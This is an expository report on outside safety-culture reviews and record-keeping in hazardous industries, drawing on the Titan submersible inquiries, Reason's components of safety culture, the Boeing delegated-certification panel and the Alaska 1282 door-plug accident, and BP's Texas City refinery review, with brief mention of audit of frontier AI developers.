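# Independent safety-culture reviews, incident recording and competence retention: aviation, other hazardous industries and frontier AI developers

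## What outside reviewers examine, and why

On 18 June 2023 the submersible *Titan* imploded while descending to the wreck of the *Titanic*, killing all five people on board. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada, in *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, concluded that the carbon-fibre cylinder in its hull had probably weakened with each dive. The board traced that failure to OceanGate, which built and ran the vessel. It found that the company never established how many dives the cylinder could take, analysed its strain readings inconsistently and tended to sideline engineers who raised doubts.

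Investigators of other accidents have also looked beyond the broken part to the people responsible for it. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) held that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the loss as the foam that struck the wing. In aviation, rail, oil refining and nuclear power, outsiders also examine organisations that have not had a disaster. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Outside audit of these companies is now in dispute because they do much of the safety testing themselves and hold most of the records. Nobody has settled who else should see those records or on what terms.

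### Safety culture and safety climate

Safety culture means the shared assumptions and habits that determine how people in an organisation act on hazards, including when nobody is checking. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024), a preprint about AI assistants in cockpits and control rooms, traces the idea to the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, where actual working practices overrode written procedures. The International Atomic Energy Agency elaborated the concept two years later, defining it as the characteristics and attitudes that give nuclear safety the attention it deserves. The psychologist James Reason complained in *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997) that this definition described an ideal but not how to reach it.

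Culture is hard to examine because most of it is out of sight. The National Academies' *Safety Culture* (2024), a chapter by a committee advising the US aviation regulator, uses three levels from the organisational theorist Edgar Schein. The top level is visible things, such as whom a company promotes and punishes. The second is the values it professes in mission statements and policies. The third is assumptions so familiar that staff cannot readily put them into words. A reviewer can read the professed values quickly but has to infer the assumptions from conduct, and the two may not match. The US Coast Guard's investigators found "glaring disparities" between OceanGate's written safety protocols and its practice, according to 6abc's *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight*.

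Safety climate is narrower than safety culture and refers to the attitudes that a survey captures at one moment. Psychologists compare climate to a mood and culture to a personality. A survey taken a month after redundancies might show a poor climate in a plant whose working habits are still sound, and positive answers might hide bad habits. The National Academies committee therefore treats a survey as the start of a conversation with staff that continues in interviews and focus groups.

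Culture's effect on safety is less certain than the idea's popularity suggests. Reason opens with evidence that in 1995 a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident varied 42-fold between the world's airlines, although they flew similar aircraft with crews trained to similar standards. He attributes most of that gap to culture. The figure alone doesn't show this because, as he concedes, airlines also differ in money and in the country they fly from. Two decades later, Bisbey et al. (2019), in *Safety Culture*, still found the literature disjointed and unclear about how the parts of an organisation shape its safety culture. The sensible course for a reviewer is to follow Reason and treat culture as a set of practices that can be looked for one at a time.

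### Reason's five components

Reason names four practices, which he calls reporting, just, flexible and learning cultures. Together they produce an informed culture, in which the people who manage and operate a system know its current condition. He treats an informed culture as equivalent to a safety culture when the aim is to prevent large accidents.

In a reporting culture, staff report their own errors and near-misses. British Airways required flight crews to report any safety-related event, and said it would not normally discipline anyone for a reported incident unless the person had taken a risk that no reasonably prudent colleague would have taken. The filing rate more than tripled between 1990 and 1995, while the number of reports graded severe or high-risk fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995. Reason considers both changes successes. He also cites a less encouraging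 Swedish study of workplace injuries, in which a new reporting scheme brought more suggestions from the workforce but no significant fall in accidents. When the researchers then trained people to recognise a critical incident, injuries became 56 per cent less severe, but no less frequent.

A **just culture** punishes recklessness but not honest errors. James Reason rejects a blanket amnesty, which staff would not find credible. He also rejects the position of the English judge Lord Denning, who ruled in 1978 that a single lapse could justify dismissal in some highly skilled jobs. Reason argues that everyone in such a job will eventually lapse, so the rule would lead to the dismissal of the whole profession.

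Reason's alternative is a sequence of questions about each unsafe act. Did the person intend the harm? Had they taken an unauthorised substance, and if so, was there a medical reason? Did they knowingly break a procedure, and was that procedure available, workable and correct? The next question is the substitution test, which Reason takes from Neil Johnston. Would someone else with the same training and experience, seeing events as they unfolded, have behaved differently? If they probably would not have, blame serves no purpose.

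A person who fails the substitution test is not necessarily to blame either. A technician's faulty wiring of a signal box contributed to the Clapham Junction rail crash of 1988, and a properly trained colleague would not have wired it that way. But the technician was largely self-taught, hardworking and badly supervised, so Reason classes the error as system-induced. He estimates, from experience rather than a count, that perhaps 90 per cent or more of unsafe acts are blameless. The arrangement works only if staff know in advance where the line between blameless and culpable acts lies. Reason (2000) repeated this point for medical readers in *Human error*.

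In a **flexible culture**, authority passes to whoever knows most when pressure rises, and returns to the normal hierarchy afterwards. Berkeley researchers saw this on a US Navy aircraft carrier. While about 70 of its 90 aircraft were flying missions, senior non-commissioned officers advised commanders and guided lieutenants, and skill counted for more than rank. It is unclear whether a civilian company can copy this. The organisations in the Berkeley research were either military or had many key staff with a military background, and Reason suspects that their shared discipline made it safe to relax the hierarchy.

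In a **learning culture**, the organisation draws the right conclusions from its information and acts on them. Reason thinks most organisations fail at the acting, and OceanGate illustrates why. On 15 July 2022, people inside the *Titan* heard a loud bang as it surfaced. On the next dive, four days later, a strain gauge gave abnormal readings at shallow depths, a possible sign of damage in the carbon-fibre layers. The company downloaded its strain data but had no set procedure for responding to an anomaly. A thorough inspection would have meant taking the hull apart, which would have taken time and money. OceanGate kept the hull in service without that inspection, so it could not have known whether the bang caused the readings. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada could not establish that it did.

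**Informed culture.** At British Airways, for example, the safety department issued a monthly bulletin of incidents and trends. It graded each incident by the risk of recurrence and gave the status of the response, from active investigation to monitoring of a remedy already in place. A pilot or manager could see what had gone wrong and whether anyone had dealt with it.

An organisation can have all of these components and still be unsafe. Reason imagines a manager who ticks off each one, and responds by asking how many levels of management separate the head of safety from the chief executive, whether a safety post is a good career move or a place for people whose careers are over, and who judges the case when someone makes an error. An outsider can ask any company these questions, and it is harder to make the answers look better than they are than it is with a policy document.

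### The four parts of a safety management system

A safety management system is an organisation's formal procedures for finding hazards, judging and reducing risk, checking that controls work, and teaching safety. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, divides it into four parts in its *Safety Management System*. An airline that starts flying to a mountain airport would use them roughly as follows.

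- **Policy** commits senior managers to stated safety objectives, makes clear who is accountable, and gives employees a way to report problems.
- **Risk management** begins with a description of the new operation. The airline lists the hazards, such as terrain and wind, judges how serious and how likely each one is, and adds controls, perhaps extra simulator training.
- **Assurance** tests whether those controls work once flights begin, through audits, employee reports and data. If crews still approach too fast, the problem goes back to risk management for a better control.
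- **Promotion** covers training, communication and the spreading of lessons to everyone whose work touches the route.

A safety management system depends mainly on the loop between risk management and assurance, because a control that looked adequate on paper may fail in use. People also have to want to run that loop. According to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture*, European aviation managers thought that safety management systems and standard operating procedures were enough until two collisions, one on a runway at Milan's Linate airport in 2001 and the other in mid-air near Überlingen in 2002. They then came to see the management system as competence in safety, and culture as the motivation to use it. Australia's regulator, CASA, takes the same view in *Safety culture* (2021), which states that culture ultimately determines how effective the system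 is. A reviewer who checks only that the procedures exist therefore misses whether people are motivated to use them, which is harder to examine.

### Four kinds of outside scrutiny

Outside reviewers can notice problems that insiders have stopped seeing. At OceanGate, the Canadian board saw signs of groupthink (pressure to agree at the expense of testing other views) and confirmation bias (the habit of discounting evidence against what one already believes). It described oversight by an independent third party as one of the main defences. OceanGate did consult outside experts early in its history, but it typically rejected advice that went against its plans. Outside advice gives little protection if the company is free to ignore it and nobody else reads it. So it matters who orders an examination, who pays, what the examiners may see and who reads the result. The usual arrangements follow,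 though individual cases depart from them.

| Kind of scrutiny | Who orders it | Who pays | Access | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's inspection | The regulator, under standing law | The public, or the industry through fees | A legal right to see what the rules cover | The regulator and the company; publication varies |
| Accident investigation | A state body, after an accident | The public | Legal powers over wreckage, records and witnesses | Everyone, in a published report |
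| One-off independent review | A legislature, minister, regulator or company board | Whoever ordered it, or the company under review | Whatever the terms of reference grant | Whoever ordered it, and the public if they publish |
| Standing audit or peer review | The company, or an industry body it belongs to | The company, through fees or dues | What the contract or membership rules grant, at each visit | The company and the auditing body; the public seldom in full |

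Inspection is backed by law but covers only what the regulator knows about and chooses to examine. Transport Canada, the federal transport department, knew that the *Titan* was operating from St. John's. Its officials saw that the support ship was Canadian and certified, concluded that oversight was in place, and never visited. The *Titan* was not an unusual case, because about 75 per cent of Canada's commercial fleet needs no certificate to operate, and the department conducts no mandatory inspections of those vessels.

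Accident investigators usually have the strongest powers, but they arrive too late to help the people on board. Their purposes also differ. The Canadian board may not assign fault or determine liability, which should make witnesses more willing to talk. The US Coast Guard's inquiry into the same Titan implosion did look for misconduct and negligence, 6abc reported. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that OceanGate had tested the vessel inadequately and did not know it was damaged (Fatimah, 2025, *Titan sub imploded due to engineering flaws*). The three inquiries' findings about the company agree closely, which is some reassurance that they do not depend on who investigated.

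A one-off independent review can examine budgets, promotions and the treatment of people who object, which an inspector's checklist does not cover. Once the reviewers deliver their recommendations, they have no further power over the company unless someone appoints an independent monitor to report for a fixed term on whether the company carries them out. Reviewers also depend on the information they are given. For example, the National Academies committee learned the general results of the FAA's own 2023 safety-culture survey from a briefing by agency officials, who gave their interpretation of answers from 37 per cent of the staff.

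Standing audits repeat the examination, usually against a stated standard. In shipping, private bodies called classification societies set technical rules for vessels and survey them, normally at the owner's expense. Classification is voluntary for submersibles in many countries, and OceanGate operated without it. Peer review is similar, but the reviewers are practitioners from other organisations in the industry. Repetition lets an auditor check whether last year's problem remains, but a company that pays for the audit may also be able to choose the auditor. Europe's air traffic control providers have accepted a version that examines safety culture, in which independent evaluators collect anonymous questionnaires and then hold confidential workshops with staff to find out the reasons for the answers. Providers in 33 states have taken part, most of them more than once.

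### Why records and experienced staff matter to all four

All of these outsiders rely on evidence that the organisation leaves. An inspector checks records against a rule, and an auditor checks them against a standard or the previous visit. An investigator uses them to reconstruct events, and a reviewer uses them to find out whether people do what the manual requires. Legal powers do not help if nobody recorded the information. OceanGate's builders ground down raised areas on the *Titan*'s cylinder between layers, which cuts carbon-fibre strands and can weaken the structure. They did not document how much they removed, so the Canadian investigators could not determine it afterwards. Some strain gauges had also stopped working, and nobody could say when.

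A company needs people who can interpret its records. An experienced engineer knows which readings are odd and which procedures everyone skips, and can tell a reviewer. OceanGate had high turnover among its specialists, some of whom left because of pushback when they raised safety concerns. The Republic's *Titan sub disaster tied to ignored warnings and weak oversight* reports the Coast Guard's finding that the company used firings, and the threat of them, to keep staff and contractors quiet. By 2023 the company was short of expertise in engineering and marine operations. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada thought the company probably had too little knowledge left to understand the risk this shortage created.

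Examining bodies also need experienced people, because an inspector who cannot follow the engineering has to rely on the company's explanation, however much access the inspector has. The National Academies committee that reviewed the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster listed inadequate staffing and insufficient technical competence among the weaknesses of Japan's nuclear regulator, along with its lack of independence from the industry.

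## Boeing: a review ordered by Congress, and the accident that overtook it

A regulator that is short of engineers can use those of the company it regulates, as the FAA does at Boeing. More than 1,000 people there approve designs, witness tests and inspect parts on the agency's behalf. After two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, Congress ordered a panel of experts to examine whether the company was fit to do that work. The FAA published the panel's findings in February 2024 in the *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. Seven weeks earlier, a door-sized section of fuselage had blown out of a nearly new 737 over Oregon.

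### How delegated certification works

The FAA has to approve an airliner's design and the system that produces it before the aircraft can carry passengers. Under delegated certification, formally called an Organization Designation Authorization, the agency lets a manufacturer's own staff give some of those approvals. Congress first let federal aviation officials delegate such work in the 1920s, and a 2005 rule widened the scope for whole organisations to take it on if they could show competence, integrity and expertise. Boeing received its authorisation in 2009.

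Suppose Boeing redesigns a bracket in the wing. Its design engineers gather evidence that the bracket meets the regulations. A "unit member", who also works at Boeing but belongs to a separate group, checks that evidence and decides on the FAA's behalf whether to accept it. When making this decision, the unit member is legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it. Boeing must give unit members enough authority and ensure that their other duties don't interfere. An FAA team oversees the group.

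The FAA gains the judgement of people who know the aircraft well. But Boeing still sets their pay and decides their promotions, so a unit member who rejects a design may be delaying their employer's product.

That weakness became a political issue after 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software acting on a faulty sensor reading repeatedly pushed the nose down. The House transportation committee investigated and concluded that the FAA's oversight structure created inherent conflicts of interest. Congress then passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020.

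Section 103 of the Act set up the expert panel to answer three main questions. Did Boeing's safety management foster a safety culture, by the standard of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency? Had the company instilled a commitment to safety above all other priorities in the people who supported delegated work? And was it capable of making reasonable decisions on the FAA's behalf? In principle the review covered every company with delegated authority to design and produce large airliners, but only Boeing's commercial aircraft business met the Act's definitions. Congress did not direct the panel to investigate any particular accident. The members first met in March 2023, more than two years after the Act passed.

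### Who sat on the panel, and what they could see

Congress set the panel's make-up by category, and the FAA chose the members, except that the unions named their own. Five of the 24 were FAA officials with oversight experience, including the manager of the office that supervises Boeing. Six represented unions, two each for pilots, for FAA engineers and inspectors, and for the workers who design and assemble airliners. Four came from airlines and four from other companies with delegated authority, such as Gulfstream and Pratt & Whitney. The other five were two people from NASA, two academics and a lawyer. The lawyer was not allowed to have worked for Boeing in the previous ten years.

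The panel's members had relevant expertise. Someone who runs delegated certification at Gulfstream, for example, can tell when Boeing's version of it is odd. But few of them were disinterested. The airlines buy from Boeing, the engine makers sell to it, two of the unions bargain with it, and the FAA officials were judging an arrangement that their own agency ran. Their interests at least differed, and the panel did criticize the FAA. It addressed seven recommendations to the agency alone. It also reported that, according to FAA staff, managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled the FAA's oversight team and the unit members without consulting them.

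Each member signed two confidentiality agreements, one with the FAA and one with Boeing. Boeing then supplied more than 4,000 pages, all stamped proprietary. The agreements barred members from using assistants to go through this material and from printing proprietary information in the report. The public can therefore read the panel's verdict on Boeing's manuals but cannot check it against the passages behind it.

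The panel reinterpreted seven existing surveys, conducted by Boeing and by the machinists' and engineers' unions, rather than running its own. It sorted the answers as positive or negative against the questions in the Act. Using both company and union surveys gave some protection against bias in any one source. But the panel had to accept questions that others had written for other purposes, and its report contains no response rates.

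The interviews were a better source. Panel members held more than 250 of them over 11 weeks, each lasting at least an hour, with FAA staff and with Boeing employees at six sites or by remote link. The Boeing interviewees ranged from line workers to senior executives and a board member. Yet Boeing arranged the logistics, and every request to the company went through two contacts it had appointed. Some interviewees said that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The panel did not report what the lawyers said, and such a briefing may be routine, but it is unlikely to encourage a nervous employee to speak freely. The criticisms staff made under these conditions therefore deserve more weight than their praise.

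It is harder to say how common the criticisms were, because the panel wrote of "many" employees, "some" employees and occasionally "a majority" without giving counts. The panel acknowledged that its assessment of culture was mainly qualitative and advised Boeing to hire outside specialists for regular assessments.

The panel partly made up for Boeing's control over access by putting the burden of proof on the company. Boeing had to demonstrate its commitment to safety, so it could not protect itself by providing no evidence. Some of the findings therefore record an absence of evidence. When the panel reported that it had seen no measures of whether a reform worked, it meant that Boeing supplied none on request.

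### The 27 findings

| Subject | Findings | Recommendations | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety culture | 7 | 14 | Staff were unsure how to report hazards and doubted that reporting was safe |
| Safety management system | 8 | 17 | Procedures followed the ICAO and FAA frameworks, but many workers did not know their part in them |
| Delegated certification | 7 | 14 | Unit members could still suffer retaliation, and experienced ones were leaving |
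| Other safety matters | 5 | 8 | Pilots and specialists in human factors had too little influence |

Boeing had made many changes since the crashes. In 2019 its board set up a permanent safety committee, and the company opened Speak Up, an online channel for confidential reports. It appointed a chief aerospace safety officer in 2021 and moved the administration of delegated certification away from the design engineers. In 2022 it added an ombudsperson for unit members. The panel credited the reorganisation with reducing the opportunities for interference, but complained that senior managers described a safety culture that people lower down often did not recognise.

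Boeing managers who decided their staff's pay, promotions and discipline could also be assigned to investigate safety reports, including those from their own part of the organisation. The panel found that this made some employees hesitate to report for fear of retaliation, and it recommended an investigation process with enough autonomy to be credible.

Boeing's governing document for safety management named Speak Up as a preferred reporting channel, but interviewees doubted that it was anonymous. They were also unsure which of several systems to use, and those who did report did not consistently learn the outcome. Most preferred to tell their manager, which may settle a problem quickly. However, the panel could not verify that managers recorded these reports, and the reports did not consistently enter the safety management system. If ten people each told a different manager about the same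 hazard, the pattern might therefore never be noticed. The panel told Boeing to log and track informal reports, explain Speak Up's anonymity better and give timely feedback to people who made reports.

**Retaliation against unit members.** After the reorganisation, Boeing could still influence unit members' salaries and the ranking that decides who is furloughed (put on temporary unpaid leave) first. Some members said that after they raised concerns, their superiors treated them differently or made changes to their assignments that they had not requested. Ordinary company supervisors also took part in the annual audit of how engineers performed their delegated work. Some of those engineers had little contact with their new supervisors and kept reporting to their old ones. The written procedures still described the old structure.

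Boeing told the panel about many initiatives to protect the judgement of unit members, but provided no figures on their results when asked. Panel members concluded that the company was not actively monitoring whether the initiatives worked. Boeing also counted how many employees completed its safety management courses but did not measure what they could do afterwards.

Finding 18 concerns competence retention, the practices that keep enough qualified and practised people in an organisation for it to work safely. Interviewees told the panel that experienced staff were leaving without replacement and that efforts to keep them were late or ineffective. The panel counted Boeing's incentive pay for unit members as a positive step. It judged current numbers sufficient but saw experience declining, partly because senior people had left or retired during the pandemic.

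The remaining experts had to approve more of the work themselves, which left them less time to train successors. Staff described a similar loss among the FAA employees who oversee Boeing. The panel asked Boeing for a sustained plan to recruit and keep unit members, and asked the FAA to improve retention of its own overseers.

Human factors, the study of how people use and misuse equipment, had already declined in this way. The panel called Boeing's cockpit work on the 757 and 767 the gold standard of its time, when pilots, engineers and human-factors specialists worked closely together around Seattle. Reorganisation, decentralisation, downsizing and the headquarters move then eroded that group's influence. Senior managers told the panel that they were rebuilding it, and the panel urged them to hurry.

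**The safety management system.** Boeing had doubts about formal safety management long before the crashes. When the FAA asked manufacturers in 2009 about requiring it, Boeing replied that it supported the principles but that the benefits to itself "are expected to be small". It mainly worried that new rules might disrupt systems that already worked. In 2015, it nevertheless pledged to adopt a safety management system as part of a settlement with the FAA.

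Employees told the panel that the new system should run alongside the existing safety processes without disturbing them, but the panel found that running both confused people about what each was measuring. Employees in every discipline also doubted that the new system would last. Boeing had detailed procedures for applying the system to product decisions but none for identifying which business decisions affected safety, so a decision to cut jobs or speed up production might go ahead without anyone assessing the hazard.

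**Executive pay.** The panel examined the bonus formula that Boeing had disclosed to shareholders for 2022. Operational performance had a weight of 15 per cent, a third of which (five percentage points) was for product safety. The company's overall score was 116 per cent, so product safety contributed about 4 per cent of the annual award (5 divided by 116). That figure leaves out some of the pressure on executives. The board's safety committee also advised on individuals' safety performance, and from 2020 the board's rules provided for taking back pay from executives who were negligent in certain safety matters. Both measures depend on judgement, whereas the five points had a fixed weight in the formula.

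### The missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, Alaska Airlines flight 1282 left Portland with 177 people on board. About six minutes later, at nearly 15,000 feet, a door plug roughly 29 inches wide and 59 inches high flew out beside row 26, leaving a hole in the cabin wall. The plug filled an opening where some airlines have an extra exit. The two seats nearest the hole were empty. The rush of air pulled the shirt off a 15-year-old in the row ahead, and his mother thought he had gone out through the hole. Eight people suffered minor injuries, and the crew landed safely.

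According to *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, the plug can come out only if it first slides upward past 12 stops. Four bolts prevent this. The bolt holes showed none of the damage that bolts would have caused as the plug tore free, so the bolts were missing by then. Washers had left faint outlines around the upper holes, so bolts had been fitted earlier and later removed. Without them, the plug moved upward by fractions of an inch over earlier flights. Alaska had received the aircraft about three months before the accident.

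On 1 September 2023, staff at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, found five faulty rivets next to the plug. Spirit AeroSystems, which supplied the fuselage, had to replace them, but only Boeing's employees could open the plug to give access. The job took more than two weeks. A Spirit contractor recorded that he had replaced the rivets, but Boeing's inspectors found that someone had only painted over them. Spirit said the contractor had confused the aircraft with another one. On 17 September someone noted in Boeing's tracking system that any removal of the plug would first need a written record. By the next morning the plug was open, but nobody had made the record.

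A removal record lists each step for putting a disturbed part back and who must sign for that step. Without one, nobody had a written instruction to refit the bolts and no inspector was prompted to check them. Someone closed the plug on the evening of 19 September, when none of the door team was on duty. A photograph that Boeing staff texted to one another at about 6:39 p.m. shows it shut, with no bolts in the three visible positions. The next day a quality inspector signed off the job that had started with the rivets. She told investigators that this meant verifying the signatures for each step, not looking at the aircraft. By then the interior wall panels covered the plug.

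One member of the 24-person door team had about 25 years' experience with 737 doors and usually got the rare job of opening a plug. He was on leave on 18 and 19 September. Investigators interviewed four of his colleagues, who each had under two years' experience with 737 doors and had never opened a plug.

The evidence doesn't establish that his absence caused the accident. No one the investigators questioned admitted to knowing who opened the plug, and Boeing kept its security video for only 30 days. Since the NTSB never identified the person, it could not establish what training they had or whether they would have asked for his help.

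The investigators also had no cockpit audio from the flight. The voice recorder kept only the latest two hours of sound, and Alaska Airlines did not secure it in time. The audio would have helped the NTSB study how the crew handled the emergency, though not how the bolts went missing. The NTSB repeated its call for 25-hour recorders.

### Warnings that Boeing and the FAA already had

Some evidence suggests that this was a rare lapse. After the accident, the FAA grounded all 737-9s until operators had checked their plugs, and every aircraft inspected had its bolts. Boeing also had records of 62 earlier occasions since 2018 on which workers had opened or removed a plug and documented it properly. This count is weaker evidence than it seems, because it excludes any opening that nobody recorded.

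The NTSB found that the removal procedure had a much longer history of problems. Boeing's instruction for removing parts was more than 50 pages long and gave more exceptions than guidance on when a record was necessary. The company revised it substantially 11 times between 2013 and 2023. Between 2018 and 2023, it came up in 16 regulatory compliance cases, nine of which Boeing had disclosed voluntarily. Employees filed 35 Speak Up reports about it from January 2019 to April 2024, which includes the first months after the accident.

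These reports complicate the expert panel's account. Many employees distrusted Speak Up, but some used it to report this hazard, and Boeing's internal auditors found similar problems. Boeing responded with revised wording, reminders and training sessions, but unauthorised removals continued. Because the company had this information, the failure was, in James Reason's terms, one of learning culture more than of reporting culture. A Boeing executive told investigators that the company had tried to clarify or add to the instruction whenever a problem arose, which made the document more complex over time. Boeing began a formal risk assessment of removals in June 2023 but had not finished it when the accident happened.

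The FAA accepted each of Boeing's remedies. In the year to September 2023, its inspectors listed 68 alleged breaches at Renton, and none of the entries mentioned the removal instruction. The agency normally destroyed enforcement records five years after closing a case, which made a ten-year pattern hard to see. The NTSB named Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight as the probable cause of the accident, and the FAA's ineffective oversight as a contributing factor. CBS News reported that NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said at the board's June 2025 meeting that the deficiencies "should have been evident" to both Boeing and the FAA.

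The loss of experienced workers made a confusing instruction more dangerous. Boeing's monthly output of 737s was about 52 before 2018, fewer than ten at the low point of the pandemic, and 30 to 38 before the accident. To rebuild production, it hired many people who had never worked in manufacturing. The head of the 737 programme told the NTSB that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen over a decade from about half to 25 or 30 per cent.

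Boeing's senior vice president of quality knew of no risk assessment of this change, although experienced workers were reporting by early 2023 that the newcomers needed more training. Door workers learned informally on the job from colleagues, mostly on routine tasks, and Boeing kept no list of what each person had practised. The accident investigation found the same decline in experience among assembly workers that the expert panel's finding 18 described among unit members.

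### The call for a second panel

The NTSB wanted to measure the safety culture of Boeing's workforce directly. It prepared a survey for launch on 1 October 2024, but the machinists' union went on strike about two weeks before that date, and the strike lasted seven weeks. In December the NTSB cancelled the survey because the answers would no longer show what the factory had been like in September 2023.

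That left a small set of interviews. The NTSB asked 15 people from the production line what a safety management system was, and none could say. Most were comfortable taking concerns to their managers, although a few feared reprisal. Several mentioned pressure to meet deadlines, but most did not consider it undue. The NTSB decided it could not assess Boeing's safety culture on this evidence. In June 2025 it recommended that the FAA convene an independent panel for a comprehensive review, and that Boeing use the findings to develop its safety management system.

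The request came only 16 months after the first panel had reported. The NTSB reasoned that the first panel had concentrated on delegated certification, and that its methods could now be used on the production lines. A later review could also examine changes that Boeing made after the accident.

Having the FAA as convener is still a problem, because the NTSB had just found that the agency's own oversight contributed to the accident. The first panel criticised the FAA, but Congress had written the panel's membership and questions into law. The NTSB attached no such terms to its proposal, and the FAA is free to decline it.

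Board member Michael Graham was more hopeful about Boeing. In a concurring statement, he counted at least 20 corrective actions the company had taken before the board published its report, and he described Boeing as focused on improving safety culture across its commercial business. He also doubted that Boeing's systems at the time would have prevented a similar accident even if workers had documented this removal properly and refitted the bolts.

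### What Boeing and the FAA did next

The expert panel gave Boeing six months to prepare an action plan with milestones and share it with the FAA. The FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations in its statement *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (5 September 2024). The agency said that it and Boeing were addressing them comprehensively and that it was tracking the completion of each one. It did not say how many were complete.

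The NTSB's 2025 report gives more detail about the actions taken, most of which come from a plan that the FAA required Boeing to write after the accident. Many of these actions address the same problems as the NTSB's recommendations but began before the NTSB issued them.

| Problem | Who raised it | Action reported by about May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing rules for removing parts | NTSB | Boeing revised the instruction in June 2024 and let only specially trained staff start a removal |
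| Informal training | NTSB | New door workers must watch each listed task, do it with help, then do it under supervision ten times |
| A plug that can be closed without bolts | NTSB | Boeing and Spirit designed extra retaining devices, with certification still to come and fitting to new aircraft likely in 2026 |
| Distrust of Speak Up | Expert panel | Boeing updated the tool to make reporting easier |
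| Too little follow-up by the FAA | Expert panel | An FAA team reviews Boeing's progress, and senior officials meet the company weekly |
| FAA audits that miss repeated faults | NTSB and the transport department's inspector general | The FAA began changes, with target dates from September 2025 to March 2028 |

The FAA also stopped Boeing from expanding 737 MAX production and set out to hire more than 15 additional inspectors. Boeing held meetings about quality at its main commercial sites, and more than 70,000 employees took part. It also stopped moving aircraft along the production line unless staff had reached set milestones, or had assessed the risk and made a plan to control it.

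Boeing now tracks six indicators of production health, which partly address the panel's complaint about missing measures. They include employee proficiency, hours of rework and the amount of unfinished work leaving the factory. They would probably have shown an earlier rise in untrained staff or postponed jobs. None of the six measures whether employees trust Speak Up or whether unit members fear for their careers, two of the panel's main concerns. An easier reporting tool does not resolve the doubt about anonymity either.

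These official accounts do not make clear how much of either set of recommendations Boeing and the FAA had completed by late 2026, or whether the FAA had convened the second panel. Some of the work was not due by then. A rule that the FAA issued in April 2024 gives Boeing until 2027 to replace its voluntary safety management system with a mandatory one, and the last of the FAA's own target dates falls in 2028. The expert panel left the checking to an FAA team and did not ask for an independent monitor, so the FAA tracks progress on all 53 recommendations, including the nine addressed wholly or partly to the FAA itself.

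## BP's refineries: a workforce survey and a five-year monitor

Seventeen years before the Boeing review, a panel at the oil company BP wrote its own questionnaire for a workforce of more than 10,000 and told BP's board to engage an outsider to report on progress for at least five years. Boeing's reviewers relied on surveys written by others and did not ask for an independent monitor.

### The explosion at Texas City

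On 23 March 2005, a processing tower at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled while workers were restarting it. Flammable liquid and vapour escaped through a blowdown drum, a vessel that collected overflow and vented it straight into the air. The vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170. All the dead were in or around temporary trailers, some only 121 feet from the release.

The tower's level indicator, level alarm and one control valve were already faulty when the restart began. The drum and its stack had released flammable vapour four times since 1995, though none of it had ignited. In 1992 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cited a similar drum at the refinery as unsafe, then dropped the citation.

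The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but does not regulate companies, began an inquiry. Two more serious incidents at the refinery that summer led the CSB to act before finishing its final report. On 17 August 2005 it urged BP's board to commission an independent panel to review safety oversight and culture at all five of the company's US refineries. This was the first urgent recommendation in the CSB's eight-year history. BP accepted the recommendation the same day and in October named James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to chair the panel.

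### A panel that BP appointed and paid for

The CSB had asked BP to give the panel funding, access to company records and interviews with employees. BP's chief executive, John Browne, appointed the 11 members, and the company and its lawyers vetted them for conflicts of interest. The panel included process safety engineers, a union official who monitored refinery safety nationwide and a former head of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. After the appointments, only the panel could remove a member. BP could comment on the facts in the draft report but did not control the text.

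In *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt*, the CSB's chairman acknowledged BP's funding and called the panel's work thorough, independent and credible. Her agency had proposed the panel, so she was not a detached judge. But the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) was blunt about the company that paid for its work, finding "material deficiencies" in process safety at all five refineries and criticising managers up to the board.

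The panel had weaker powers than an accident investigator. Its charter barred it from assigning blame, and it could not compel evidence or put witnesses under oath. BP withheld legally privileged documents, some emails and a small number of papers it considered sensitive. Even so, the panel and its staff read more than 340,000 pages and interviewed more than 700 people. Company lawyers sat in on interviews with senior managers, but no BP or union representatives attended the interviews with hourly workers.

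The panel also sent engineers to inspect the equipment. At the Whiting refinery in Indiana, they found pressure trapped between rupture discs and relief valves on a tower. A rupture disc is a thin barrier designed to burst when the pressure beneath it gets too high, and trapped pressure on the far side can stop it from bursting in time. Operators had recorded the abnormal pressure on seven of the eight discs in every quarterly log for two years, but nobody had acted on the records. BP corrected the fault quickly once the engineers reported it.

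### Why good injury figures misled BP

Personal safety concerns hazards that usually hurt one worker at a time, such as slips, falls and vehicle accidents, and it depends largely on training and protective equipment. Process safety concerns releases of dangerous material or energy, which can kill many people at once, including neighbours of the plant. It depends on many controls working together, from alarms and inspections to plant design, and a worker standing nearby may have no influence over most of them.

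BP tracked personal safety closely, mainly through the recordable injury rate. This is the number of injuries multiplied by 200,000 and divided by the hours worked, which is roughly the yearly injuries per 100 workers. BP's rates were better than the industry average and improving. Its executives took this as a sign that process safety was also acceptable, and the panel concluded that the figures had given them false confidence. The four earlier vapour releases at Texas City show how this could happen, because a vapour cloud that drifts away without hurting anyone does not raise the injury rate.

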